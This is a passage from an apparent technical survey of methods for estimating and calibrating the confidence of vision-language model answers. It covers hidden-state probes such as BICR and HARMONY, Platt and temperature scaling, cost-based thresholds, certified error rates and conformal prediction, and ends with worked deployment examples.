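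**CCPS** comes from *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025). It rests on the idea that a small change to the hidden state should alter a correct prediction less easily than an incorrect one. For each token of the answer, the method uses the gradient to find a direction **u** of length 1 that weakens the prediction. It then moves the hidden state along that direction in five steps:

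$$\mathbf{h}_k=\mathbf{h}+4k\,\mathbf{u},\qquad k=1,\dots,5$$

If the model answers "yellow", the answer is fragile if "green" overtakes it after the first step and stable if "yellow" is still the most probable token after the fifth. CCPS records 75 features for every token, including its original probability, the distance needed to change the prediction, and how far the output distribution moves. A small network turns these features into a confidence score.

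The largest step has a norm of 20, a setting carried over from text-only models. The norms of hidden states vary between models, so the same step can change the hidden states slightly in one model and drastically in another. This may help explain why CCPS had an AUROC of 0.73 on LLaVA-NeXT-13B but only 0.45, worse than guessing, on Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Method | Classifier | Fitted parameters on Gemma 3 27B |
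|---|---|---|
| P(I Know) | MLP, size chosen by search | 2.2 million on average |
| SAPLMA | MLP with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units | 1.4 million |
| InternalInspector | ResNet18 and an MLP | 11.3 million |
| CCPS | Small convolutional network | 21,778 |

### Adding token probabilities

In *HARMONY*, Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues (2025) give a classifier both hidden states and token probabilities. They argue that hidden states reflect how the model has interpreted the image, while token probabilities show where in the answer it was uncertain. For example, if a man in a picture is looking down and the model writes "The man is looking up", most of the uncertainty should be at the last word.

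HARMONY builds on VisualBERT, a transformer with 113 million parameters that takes text and image features. Its inputs are the words of the question and answer, the probability of each answer token, and the hidden states for all these words from one layer of the vision-language model. It converts the probabilities to discrete levels, as LARS does. A learned projection converts the hidden states to the format VisualBERT uses for image features. Training updates the whole transformer to predict whether the answer is correct.

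Mushtaq and colleagues tested InstructBLIP and two versions of LLaVA on A-OKVQA and OK-VQA. The AUROCs here are averages over the six combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HARMONY | Text, token probabilities and hidden states | 0.818 |
| LARS | Text and token probabilities | 0.793 |
| MSF, an MLP | Hidden states | 0.766 |
| Length-normalized probability | Token probabilities, no training | 0.749 |
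| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers, no training | 0.744 |

HARMONY performed best in all six combinations. On A-OKVQA with the smaller LLaVA, a system that accepted a 10% error rate could show 61% of its answers using HARMONY, 51% using LARS and 44% using MSF. LARS, which needs only grey-box access, ranked answers better than the MLP on hidden states in every combination. White-box access was therefore useful here for supplementing token probabilities, but not for replacing them.

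The comparison may favour HARMONY slightly, because Mushtaq and colleagues tried every fourth layer and reported the best one, an option LARS does not have. They also trained a separate classifier on each dataset's own training questions, so the results do not show how well HARMONY performs on unfamiliar questions.

### Which layer to read

The best layer differs between models. For HARMONY, it was in the interior of both LLaVA models but at the end of InstructBLIP. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) chose layer 31 of 32 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 15 of 18 for PaliGemma-3B and 25 of 28 for Qwen2-VL-7B. A developer should choose the layer using held-back questions that are not in the final test.

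Mann and colleagues also tested whether LLaVA relies on the same hidden-state values as the probe. They trained a probe with a penalty that set most of its weights to zero, so it used only about 5% to 6% of the 4,096 values. Zeroing the five most important values inside LLaVA lowered its accuracy on 200 questions from 54.5% to 52.5%, while zeroing five random values had no effect. This suggests that the probe uses some of the same information as the model, but the difference is only four answers. Zeroing the top ten values changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in PaliGemma and did not change it in Qwen2-VL.

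### BICR: training with a black image

The designs above are trained only on hidden states computed with the real image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues argue that such a probe cannot distinguish states shaped by the image from those shaped by the question alone. During training, their method, BICR (Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking), adds a comparison with states computed without the real image.

1. **Compute the real state.** Run the model on the image and question, and save the final-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt.
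2. **Compute the black state.** Replace the image with a black rectangle of the same size, keep the question, and save the state at the same position.
3. **Score both.** Pass the two states through the same MLP to get the scores $c^{\text{real}}$ and $c^{\text{black}}$.
4. **Update the MLP.** Adjust its weights to reduce a loss with three terms.

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{Brier}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}$$

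The first term is the weighted cross-entropy between the real-image score and the label y. The second is the Brier score of the same predictions. It has no class weights, so it pulls the scores back towards the true frequencies. The third term compares the two views:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}=\frac{\sum_i y_i\,\max\bigl(0,\ \gamma-(c_i^{\text{real}}-c_i^{\text{black}})\bigr)}{\sum_i y_i}$$

The margin γ is the smallest gap between the two scores that avoids a penalty. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the model correctly answers "yellow". If the probe gives 0.80 with the photograph and 0.75 with the black rectangle, the gap is 0.05, which is 0.05 below the margin, so the penalty is 0.05. If the score with the black rectangle falls to 0.60, the penalty is zero.

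The factor $y_i$ removes incorrect answers from the ranking term. If a correct answer depended on the image, confidence should fall when the image is removed. An incorrect answer should have low confidence with or without the image, so it needs no gap between the two scores, and requiring one could raise its score on the real image.

If the model would correctly answer "yellow" with or without the photograph, its hidden states for the real and black images may be nearly the same. When the two states are identical, the MLP gives them the same score whatever its weights, so the penalty stays at γ and has no influence on training. The ranking term therefore acts mainly on questions where the image changes the hidden state, and it encourages the MLP to rely on the parts of the state that change.

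BICR uses the black state only in the ranking term. After training, the MLP's weights are fixed, and scoring a new question takes one run with the real image, so BICR then needs no more compute than P(I Know). However, it applies a pattern learned from the training questions and does not check whether a new answer depends on its image, whereas VAUQ tests this by hiding image patches.

### How much the ranking term helps

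Khanmohammadi and colleagues retrained BICR without one or both of the added terms. P(I Know) is a second comparison. It uses the same hidden state and the same search over network sizes and settings, but is trained with cross-entropy alone. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | BICR | Without the ranking term | Cross-entropy only | P(I Know) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.801 | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.772 |
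| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.789 | 0.729 | 0.722 | 0.773 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.764 | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.738 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.811 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.785 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.766 | 0.753 | 0.759 | 0.761 |
| Average | 0.786 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.766 |

Removing the ranking term lowered AUROC on every model, by an average of 3.3 points (0.033). BICR's average gain over P(I Know) is 2.1 points. The last two columns should match because they describe the same method, but they differ by 1.3 points on average, mostly because of a gap of about five points on LLaVA-NeXT-13B. The cause is unclear, so 2.1 points is the more cautious estimate of what BICR's extra loss terms add.

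The effect on calibration is less certain. Average ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.081 without the ranking term and to 0.085 without the Brier term, but neither change was statistically significant when the test treated each model as one observation. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the ranking term made calibration worse, raising ECE from 0.049 to 0.089.

The ranking term applies only to correct answers, but it mainly lowered the scores of incorrect ones, whose average fell from 0.49 to 0.42. The average for correct answers fell only from 0.72 to 0.70. One explanation is that the hidden states behind wrong answers more often resemble those produced with a black image, so a probe that learns to lower its score for a missing image also lowers it for those answers.

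The ranking term reduced overconfidence at high scores. Among answers with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, 72% were correct with the ranking term and 64% without it. BICR was underconfident at low scores, as 38% of the answers with scores between 0.2 and 0.3 were correct. The class weights in the cross-entropy term push the scores toward underconfidence.

### Is black the best blank image?

On Qwen3-VL-8B, Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced the black rectangle with four other images and trained the probe again.

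| Second image | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Black | 0.801 |
| The original with its pixels shuffled | 0.722 |
| Random noise | 0.704 |
| The original, heavily blurred | 0.701 |
| White | 0.678 |

They conclude that the second image should contain as little information as possible, since noise and blur still give the model something to interpret. The result for white images does not fit this explanation well, because a white rectangle is as empty as a black one but performed worst.

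The alternatives also did worse than training with no second image, which gave 0.772 on the same model. The AUCPR results suggest a problem with the comparison, since the black image scored 0.90 but the others scored 0.51 to 0.54, below the chance level of about 0.69 for this model. These low values would make sense if the evaluation of the four alternatives had treated incorrect answers as the class to detect, because chance would then be 0.31. If their training also used reversed labels, the ranking term would have applied to the wrong answers, which could explain the poor AUROCs. The experiment shows that the black image works on one model, but it is weak evidence that the black image works best.

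### Limits of BICR

BICR needs white-box access, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues leave open how to apply the same contrast through a text-only interface.

The evidence for BICR also comes mostly from short answers. The tests limited replies to 64 tokens, and only 60 of the 30,514 questions were open-ended, so the results give little indication of how BICR handles long descriptions.

BICR uses a proxy for visual grounding. A difference between the hidden states for the real image and the black image shows that the image affected the model's internals, which Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe as necessary but not sufficient for grounding. For example, a photograph's brightness and indoor setting might change the hidden state even if the model answers "yellow" without using the colour of the banana.

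BICR nonetheless did well on answers that stayed the same when the image changed, with a significantly lower Brier score than the other methods in 31 of 35 comparisons.

### New labels for each model version

The marks and the classifier are specific to one model, so a developer who switches models has to repeat the whole procedure. BICR also needs the hidden states for black images, which a developer can compute once and reuse for every training run.

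An update to the same model is riskier in one respect, because it may not produce an error message. If the new version's hidden states have the same length, the old probe will still run and return plausible scores, even if those scores no longer have the same meaning. Changing the prompt template or how the software resizes images can have a similar effect. A team should therefore record the exact model version and settings used for each probe, and test the probe on freshly labelled answers after any change.

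### Transfer to new kinds of question

A probe can also fail when the questions change, even if the model stays the same. Its score, like stated confidence trained with VL-Calibration, may mostly reflect how often the model gets each kind of question right.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this by training only on GQA. The table shows AUROCs averaged over Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-NeXT-13B and InternVL3.5-14B, and includes P(True) as a training-free reference.

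| Test questions | BICR | P(I Know) | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (same source as training) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GMAI-MMBench (medical images) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| MME-Finance (financial charts) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| MMMU-Pro, four options (university level) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

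The probes transferred well to POPE, which also consists of simple questions about everyday photographs. They did much worse on medical and university-level questions, and they ranked answers worse than P(True) did on financial charts and MMMU-Pro. BICR's AUROC on MMMU-Pro was below 0.5 for DeepSeek-VL2, but this estimate is less stable because the model answered only 11% to 19% of the questions correctly.

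Khanmohammadi and colleagues attribute P(True)'s success on these sets to scores that bunch near the extremes on small datasets. Bunching is unlikely to explain it, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and moves towards 0.5 when scores tie. Each version of MMMU-Pro also has about 1,700 questions, too many for chance to explain an AUROC above 0.7. A probe is worth comparing with P(True) before a team relies on it for questions that differ from the training set.

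BICR and P(I Know) perform almost equally well within each dataset, but BICR leads by 2.1 points when all questions are pooled. The pooled gain must therefore come mostly from pairs of answers in different datasets, such as a correct answer from POPE and an incorrect one from MMMU-Pro. BICR orders these pairs better because it lowers its scores more on the harder datasets. With each dataset weighted equally across all five models, P(I Know) has a slightly higher AUROC (0.684 against 0.681), but BICR a much lower ECE (0.138 against 0.213). BICR's training therefore helps a system that handles a mixture of easy and hard questions more than one that handles a single kind.

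Results from Mann and colleagues vary just as much between tasks. On a hard subset of POPE, their probes had AUROCs of 0.96 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.97 for Qwen2-VL-7B, but 0.74 for PaliGemma-3B. Across four benchmarks and three models, the probes beat the model's output probability in only seven of 12 comparisons. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, the output probability had an AUROC of 0.89 and the probe 0.80. The highest figures are also uncertain because the test set was small. It contained 20% of the 1,000 POPE questions, or about 200, and Qwen2-VL answers about 87% of POPE correctly, which would leave only about 25 wrong answers.

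Some designs try to keep a probe from learning features specific to one dataset. *VIB-Probe* (2026) trains a hallucination detector on signals from the model's attention, using an information bottleneck that penalizes the classifier for how much of the input it retains. The paper trains the detector on one part of POPE, tests it on other benchmarks, including tasks where the model writes free text, and concludes that the bottleneck filters out biases specific to the training set.

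Another approach compares right and wrong answers to the same problem. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) describes this for language models that judge computer programs. For each problem, the method subtracts the hidden state for a failing program from the hidden state for a passing one, then finds the main direction that these differences share. Subtraction removes much of what the two states have in common, including the topic. A developer could build similar pairs for images by sampling several answers to each question and marking each answer right or wrong. The classifier would need to read a hidden state from the end of the answer, because the state at the end of the prompt is the same for every answer.

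### When the score comes too early

P(I Know) and BICR assume that the hidden state at the end of the prompt already contains evidence about whether the answer will be correct. That is plausible for "What colour is the banana?", because the next token is the answer, but less so when the model has to combine several facts first.

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) uses puzzles in which the model has to find a valid combination of items. It trains two kinds of probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, choosing the layer on separate data. One predicts whether each item belongs to the solution, and the other predicts whether the model's full answer will be valid. On one set of visual puzzles, the item probes had average AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73, depending on the model, while the answer probes had only 0.52 to 0.61. Results were similar when the prompt gave the puzzle as text,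 so poor vision does not explain the difference. The hidden states contained information about parts of the solution but little about whether the model would combine them correctly.

For such questions, a probe applied at the end of the answer can use more information, because the hidden states by then reflect what the model has generated. An early score can still help a system filter out questions the model seems very unlikely to answer correctly, but a high early score is not enough reason to trust the answer that follows.

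## Calibration, thresholds and the choice of method for a deployment

Many raw confidence scores are not probabilities. UMPIRE's score can be negative, and answers with a stated confidence of 95% may be right only 75% of the time. To act on a score, a developer has to convert it to a probability or find a cut-off that works, and then decide whether the method is worth the resources it needs.

### From a raw score to a probability

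Min-max scaling needs no labels. The developer computes the uncertainty score v for a sample of questions, notes the smallest and largest values, and sets

$$c=1-\frac{v-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}.$$

If the scores in the sample range from −4 to 1, an answer with a score of −3 gets a confidence of 0.8. Adding a single unusual question with a score of 6 would widen the range and raise that confidence to 0.9.

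Min-max scaling is linear, so it gives accurate probabilities only if the error rate rises linearly with the score. The lowest-scoring answer in the sample must also be almost certainly right, and the highest-scoring answer almost certainly wrong. If the least certain answer in an easy sample has a 70% chance of being right, min-max scaling gives it a confidence of 0. Lau and colleagues measured how linear the relationship is by sorting answers into bins and correlating each bin's score with its error rate. On image questions, the correlation averaged 0.91 for UMPIRE, 0.79 for EigenScore and 0.64 for semantic entropy.

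Platt scaling uses labelled answers to fit a curve instead:

$$c=\sigma(as+b),$$

where s is the raw score and σ is the same function that turns a probe's output into a probability. Fitting chooses a and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss on the labelled answers. With a = 8 and b = −6.5, for example, a stated confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.80 becomes 0.48.

Lau and colleagues compared min-max scaling with Platt scaling on five sets of image questions. They used 5% of each set without labels for min-max scaling, and a random 20% with labels for Platt scaling.

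| Score | Average ECE, min-max scaling | Average ECE, Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| UMPIRE | 0.070 | 0.029 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.090 | 0.052 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.194 | 0.036 |
| EigenScore | 0.222 | 0.049 |
| Neighbourhood consistency | 0.282 | 0.043 |

Using labels to correct the scores cut UMPIRE's expected calibration error (ECE) by more than half, and it reduced the ECE of most other scores even more. The gap in ECE between the best and worst scores shrank from 0.21 to 0.02. A published ECE for an uncorrected score therefore matters mainly to a team that has no labels.

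Temperature scaling suits a model that produces a logit $z_k$ for each of several options. It divides them all by one number T before applying the softmax function:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature T above 1 spreads the probabilities out, while a T below 1 concentrates them on fewer options. The developer picks the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct options in a labelled set. The largest logit stays the largest, so the model's answer does not change.

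Temperature scaling needs little labelled data because it fits only one parameter. In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) applied it to 35 models, most of them similar to CLIP. Average ECE fell to about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for conventional image classifiers, and models calibrated on photographs stayed well calibrated on sketches. The error levelled off after 40 to 50 labelled images. These models choose from a list of labels, so a model that writes answers may need more labelled images.

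For a single confidence score, temperature scaling is a special case of Platt scaling, which computes the calibrated confidence as sigmoid(a·s + b). If s is the log-odds of the original score, temperature scaling sets a to 1/T, where T is the temperature, and b to 0. The correction that Dang and colleagues use sets a to 1 and adjusts b, and it needs only the model's accuracy.

### Why rescaling does not improve the ranking

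Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves the ranking of the scores, including ties. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so it doesn't change.

A cut-off on the rescaled score selects the same answers as some cut-off on the raw score, so a team that has labelled answers and needs only a cut-off can set it on the raw scores without converting them to probabilities. The team needs probabilities if it wants to show them to users, or if the seriousness of an error varies from one question to the next.

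Temperature scaling over several options is a partial exception, because it can change which of two questions has the more confident answer. Suppose one question has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 on two options, and another has 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 on three. The first answer has the higher confidence, but with T = 0.5 the confidences become 0.69 and 0.75, and the order reverses. This may raise or lower AUROC.

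Fitting a separate calibration curve to each type of question can also change how answers rank by confidence. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% are correct 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions but 60% of the time on counting questions, separate curves will rank the yes-or-no answers higher instead of giving both the same confidence, as a single curve would. The ranking improves because the question type adds information.

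### A threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong answer costs a company 20 and sending the question to a person costs 2. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, showing it costs 20(1 − p) on average. That is less than 2 only when p is above 0.9. In general, if an error costs W and a review costs R, the system should answer when

$$p>1-\frac{R}{W}.$$

The rule holds only if reviewers are always right. If they make a mistake 3% of the time, the expected cost of a review rises to 2 + 0.03 × 20 = 2.6, and the threshold drops to 0.87.

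The rule also works only if the scores are calibrated. If answers scored 0.95 are right only 75% of the time, the system will show them at an average cost of 5 each, when a review would have cost 2. The company loses 3,000 on 1,000 such answers. Underconfidence costs less in this example. If answers scored 0.85 are right 95% of the time, the company pays 2 to review an answer that would have cost 1 on average to show.

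A threshold of 0.9 is the lowest probability of being correct at which the system shows an answer. Most of the answers shown will have a higher probability, so their overall accuracy might be 96% rather than 90%. A company that has promised its customers 95% accuracy needs to set its threshold using the average probability over all the answers it shows.

The system should send reviewers a small random sample of its confident answers, as well as the answers below the threshold. Otherwise, the new labels available for recalibration will cover only low scores, and nobody will notice when answers scored 0.95 start to go wrong.

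### Rejection–accuracy curves

Some teams have a fixed number of reviewers instead of a known cost per error. They can use a rejection–accuracy curve to see what accuracy to expect. The curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected, with the lowest-confidence answers rejected first.

In the ten-answer example used earlier to explain ECE, four of the five answers scored 0.9 are right, as are two of the five scored 0.6. Accuracy is 60% with nothing rejected and 80% with the five answers scored 0.6 rejected. A random score would leave accuracy at about 60% at any rejection rate, while a perfect one would reach 100% after rejecting the four wrong answers. A team that can review 30% of its questions reads the curve at a rejection rate of 30%.

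The area under the rejection-accuracy curve (AURAC) averages accuracy over all rejection rates, and it depends heavily on how accurate the model is. Lau and colleagues report an AURAC for UMPIRE of 0.97 on VQAv2 and 0.39 on the mathematics questions of MathVista, although its AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.82 were fairly close. AURAC can therefore be used to compare two scores for the same set of answers, but not two models or two datasets. On the five image sets, the average AURAC was 0.71 for UMPIRE, 0.68 for semantic entropy and 0.66 for length-normalized entropy.

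### Certifying an error rate

A threshold that gives a 5% error rate on a labelled sample may give a higher one on new questions, because the sample is finite and the developer picked the threshold that looked best on it. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure that accounts for both problems.

1. **List the thresholds.** Fix a set of candidate thresholds before looking at the labelled answers.
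2. **Count.** For each threshold, count the n labelled answers that pass it and the k of these that are wrong.
3. **Bound the error rate.** Compute the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the error rate at which k or fewer errors among n answers would have a probability of only δ.
4. **Choose.** Take the lowest threshold whose bound is no higher than the target. If the list has m thresholds, use δ/m in place of δ in step 3.

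With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true error rate among accepted answers is then within the target. With δ = 0.1, certifying an error rate of 5% takes 45 accepted answers without an error for a single threshold, and 101 for 17 thresholds. Two errors in 100 accepted answers don't certify 5% even for a single threshold, because the upper bound on the true error rate is 5.2%, although the observed rate is only 2%.

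A system held to a low error rate answers few questions. Xu and colleagues scored claims such as "there is a cup in the image" by how much less probable each claim's wording became when a black image replaced the real one. On 1,440 claims, half of them false, keeping errors to 5% meant rejecting 82% of the claims, even with the threshold picked in hindsight. The share rejected depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with. In captions that LLaVA-1.5 wrote itself, about 21% of the sampled claims were false. The procedure could accept 75% of the sampled claims with a certified error rate of 20% and 24% with a rate of 10%, but none with a rate of 5%.

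Xu and colleagues then tried to recover some rejected claims by checking them against five enlarged crops of the image and keeping the highest score. The table shows the share of claims accepted in a test with one claim from each of 3,000 images.

| Target error rate | Full image only | Crops, old threshold kept | Crops for borderline claims, threshold certified again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 47% | 6% |
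| 10% | 23% | 60% | 32% |
| 20% | 28% | 80% | 42% |

The error rate in the middle column exceeded the target in all 300 random splits of the data, even though that column looks best. Taking the highest of several scores raises the scores of false claims as well as true ones, so the old threshold accepts too many false claims. Certifying the threshold again on the new scores fixes this, but coverage at the 5% target fell to 6%. The procedure had to test seven versions of the cropping rule with 17 thresholds each, and testing that many combinations makes the bound stricter.

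With any estimator, a team that adds a prompt, changes the number of samples or updates the model has to set the threshold again on scores from the new system.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In its usual form it needs a list of candidate answers, so it suits multiple-choice questions better than free text.

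1. **Score the correct options.** Take n labelled questions and compute a score for the correct option of each, where a higher score means a worse fit. The simplest choice, called LAC, is 1 minus the option's probability.
2. **Find the cut-off.** Sort the scores from low to high. For an error rate of α, the cut-off $\hat q$ is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. **Build the set.** For a new question, return every option whose score is at most $\hat q$.

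With 99 labelled questions and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For the half-ripe banana, with 0.6 on "yellow", 0.3 on "green" and 0.1 on "brown", the set contains "yellow" and "green". If the model had given "yellow" 0.95, the set would contain only "yellow".

The guarantee is

$$P\bigl(y_{\text{true}}\in C(x)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

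where C(x) is the set. It requires the labelled questions and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Random draws from one unchanging stream of questions meet this condition. A new camera, a new group of users or a new model version can break it.

The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) points out that it does not ensure small prediction sets. A model whose scores carry no information can satisfy it by returning nearly every option. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so a system can meet its target while covering 99% of easy questions and only 70% of hard ones.

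### A conformal benchmark

*The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 18 vision-language models and six multiple-choice datasets, with a target of 90%. Half of each dataset was used to find the cut-off and the other half for testing. The paper compared LAC with two other scores. One, APS, adds up the probabilities of all options at least as probable as the one in question. The other uses the gap between the two most probable options. The printed formula for this second score gives every option the same value, so it could only accept all or none of them, which suggests that the code did something else.

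The table shows the results for InternVL3-8B, the open model with the smallest average sets, using LAC.

| Dataset | Most options per question | Accuracy | Average set size | Sets with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 5 | 90.4% | 1.0 | 92.2% |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 6 | 81.8% | 1.3 | 90.4% |
| MMMU (university level) | 5 | 58.1% | 2.5 | 92.2% |
| WorldMedQA-V (medical images) | 6 | 49.9% | 3.5 | 91.9% |
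| MMMU-Pro (harder university level) | 10 | 30.6% | 6.8 | 89.3% |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 6 | 30.0% | 4.0 | 89.5% |

The answer sets contained the correct answer about as often as intended, but on medical questions they ruled out fewer than half of the options, which is little help to a doctor. On ScienceQA, the model answered 90% of questions correctly, so one answer per question already met the target, and the sets did not show which answers were doubtful.

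Azad and colleagues conclude from the smaller prediction sets of larger models that these models estimate their uncertainty better. Accuracy explains much of the difference in set size, because a more accurate model needs fewer options to reach 90% coverage, whether or not its confidence is better at picking out its errors.

Averaged over datasets and scores, coverage was between 90% and 93% for every model with token probabilities. Some individual results fell below 90%, such as 83.7% for Molmo 7B on MathVision with APS. With several hundred test questions, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the two halves of the data may not have been exchangeable.

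Azad and colleagues also set the cut-off on one dataset and tested it on another. Average coverage with APS barely changed, from 93.5% to 92.8%, but coverage fell to 83% when a cut-off from MMMU-Pro was used on MMMU or on the medical questions. The average stayed above 90% partly because APS often exceeded that level to begin with (98% on AI2D, for example).

For the closed models in the benchmark, Azad and colleagues used token probabilities from GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not return any, so the researchers asked these models to write out a likelihood for every option. They checked this substitute on GPT-4o mini, which offers both. Across five datasets, the correlation between written likelihoods and token probabilities averaged 0.29, and on MMMU-Pro it was 0.04. The average agreement is weak, although they describe it as moderate to strong.

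A poor substitute score makes the prediction sets larger but does not invalidate the guarantee, which holds for any score as long as the same score is used to find the cut-off. The closed-model results also need caution because the tables give GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 exactly the same accuracy, coverage and set sizes on all six datasets, which is almost certainly an error.

### What each method costs

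The table compares the main methods for one answer. It assumes the software keeps the token probabilities and hidden states from the original run. The label counts for the probes come from Khanmohammadi and colleagues, and the times for semantic entropy and UMPIRE come from Lau and colleagues.

| Method | Extra calls | Time beyond those calls | Labels for the raw score | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
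| Token probability of the answer | None | Negligible | None | Recalibrate |
| P(True) | 1 | Negligible | None | Check the option tokens, recalibrate |
| Self-Probing | 1 | Negligible | None | Recalibrate |
| Prompt Ensembles | 10, plus 1 to write the new wordings | Negligible | None | Recalibrate |
| Semantic entropy | One per sample | About 9 seconds | None | Recalibrate |
| UMPIRE | One per sample | Under a millisecond | None | Reset α, recalibrate |
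| P(I Know) and BICR | None | Negligible | 20,000 to train, 5,000 to choose settings | Mark new answers, retrain, recalibrate |

"Recalibrate" means labelling a fresh set of answers, usually a few hundred, and fitting the curve and the threshold again.

Semantic entropy takes 9 seconds mostly because it uses a separate language model to compare the meanings of answers. Lau and colleagues' efficiency test used 50 samples, which make up to 1,225 pairs to compare. Ten samples make at most 45 pairs, so a system that draws only ten should take much less time. UMPIRE does not need these comparisons.

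Generating the samples takes up most of UMPIRE's running time. The table gives the total time per question on VQAv2 when one Nvidia L40 processor generated the samples together.

| Samples | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 0.56 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 3.48 | 8.38 |
| AUROC | 0.849 | 0.861 | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.876 |

Five samples rank answers nearly as well as fifty, in an eighth of the time. Scoring a single answer took 0.23 seconds. Self-Probing would take longer than that but less time than five samples, since asking the model for a stated confidence brought the total to 0.43 seconds.

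For probes, nearly all the cost comes before deployment, in marking answers and training, and it returns with each new model.

### A closed model behind an API

An online shop uses a closed model to answer customers' questions about product photographs. The interface returns only text. Staff can label 300 answers.

The shop should ask the model five times for several candidate answers with a confidence for each, then average each candidate's confidences. It shows the candidate with the highest average and uses that average as the raw score. This approach was among the best in Wang and Zhang's comparison of black-box methods and clearly beat a single stated confidence, but it takes five calls instead of one. The shop then applies Platt scaling with the labelled answers and sets the threshold from its own costs.

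The evidence for this choice comes from text-only questions, so the shop should also compute Self-Probing's score for the same 300 answers. If that score ranks the answers as well as the current choice does, the shop should switch to Self-Probing and save three calls per question. It should not choose based on small differences in AUROC, because with 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.025.

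To find out whether it needs a different kind of method, the shop can resend the wrongly answered questions with a black image. If the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, averaging over replies will not catch these errors, and the shop should add altered inputs that ought to change the answer, as FESTA does. If the provider starts to return token probabilities, they are worth testing first, since they cost nothing extra for short answers.

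The shop could also run UMPIRE on an open proxy model to score the closed model's answers, and use its 300 labels to correct the calibration. But it would then have to host a model, which it was paying the provider to avoid.

### A medical triage system with labelled data

A hospital runs an open model on its own computers to mark scans as urgent or not urgent. The hospital has 12,000 past scans with confirmed findings.

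The best starting point is a P(I Know) probe trained on the hospital's own scans. The hospital has white-box access and enough labels, and the probe needs no extra model calls. Probes that Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained on everyday photographs were much worse at ranking answers on medical images, so a ready-made probe would not be suitable. BICR did no better than P(I Know) within a single dataset, so the hospital can start with the simpler design and then test whether adding black images helps.

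The hospital should divide the scans by patient into one part for training, one for choosing settings and fitting the Platt curve, and one for certifying the threshold. Two scans of the same patient are not independent, so the last part should contain only one scan per patient. Xu and colleagues kept one claim per image for the same reason.

The system needs separate thresholds for "urgent" and "not urgent" marks, because wrongly marking a scan urgent wastes a few minutes of a doctor's time, while wrongly marking one not urgent can delay treatment. If the loss is 200 for the second error and 2 for a review, the system should leave a "not urgent" mark unreviewed only when its probability of being correct is above 0.99. To certify an error rate of at most 1% among these unreviewed marks, with δ = 0.1 and one threshold, the hospital needs at least 230 accepted scans with no errors.

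It may be that few scans pass such a test. Doctors would then still read nearly all of them, but could use the score to move doubtful "not urgent" scans ahead of confident ones in the queue. Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn against accepting an answer in medicine just because its score is high, and note that scores may be less reliable for some patient groups or image styles. The hospital should therefore check calibration separately for each scanner and patient group.

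The hospital should drop the probe if P(True) or the plain token probability ranks the held-back scans as well as the probe does, because those scores need no retraining when the model changes. If the task becomes writing full reports, checking one claim at a time would suit it better, because a score from the end of the prompt cannot show which sentence is wrong.

### A fast service with no labels

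A company hosts an open model that identifies objects in users' photographs in one or two words. The company has no labelled answers and must return each reply within about a third of a second.

The company should use the token probability of the answer, which the model has already computed. The software should record it before applying any temperature setting, because a low temperature would inflate it. Any method that needs a second run is probably too slow, since UMPIRE took 0.56 seconds even with two samples in Lau and colleagues' test.

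Without labels, the company cannot know what error rate a given cut-off will produce, but it can still control how many answers it withholds. If it collects the scores of 10,000 recent answers and sets the cut-off so that the lowest tenth fall below it, the system will ask for a better photograph about 10% of the time, as long as the mix of photographs stays the same. This is safer than treating min-max scaled scores as probabilities.

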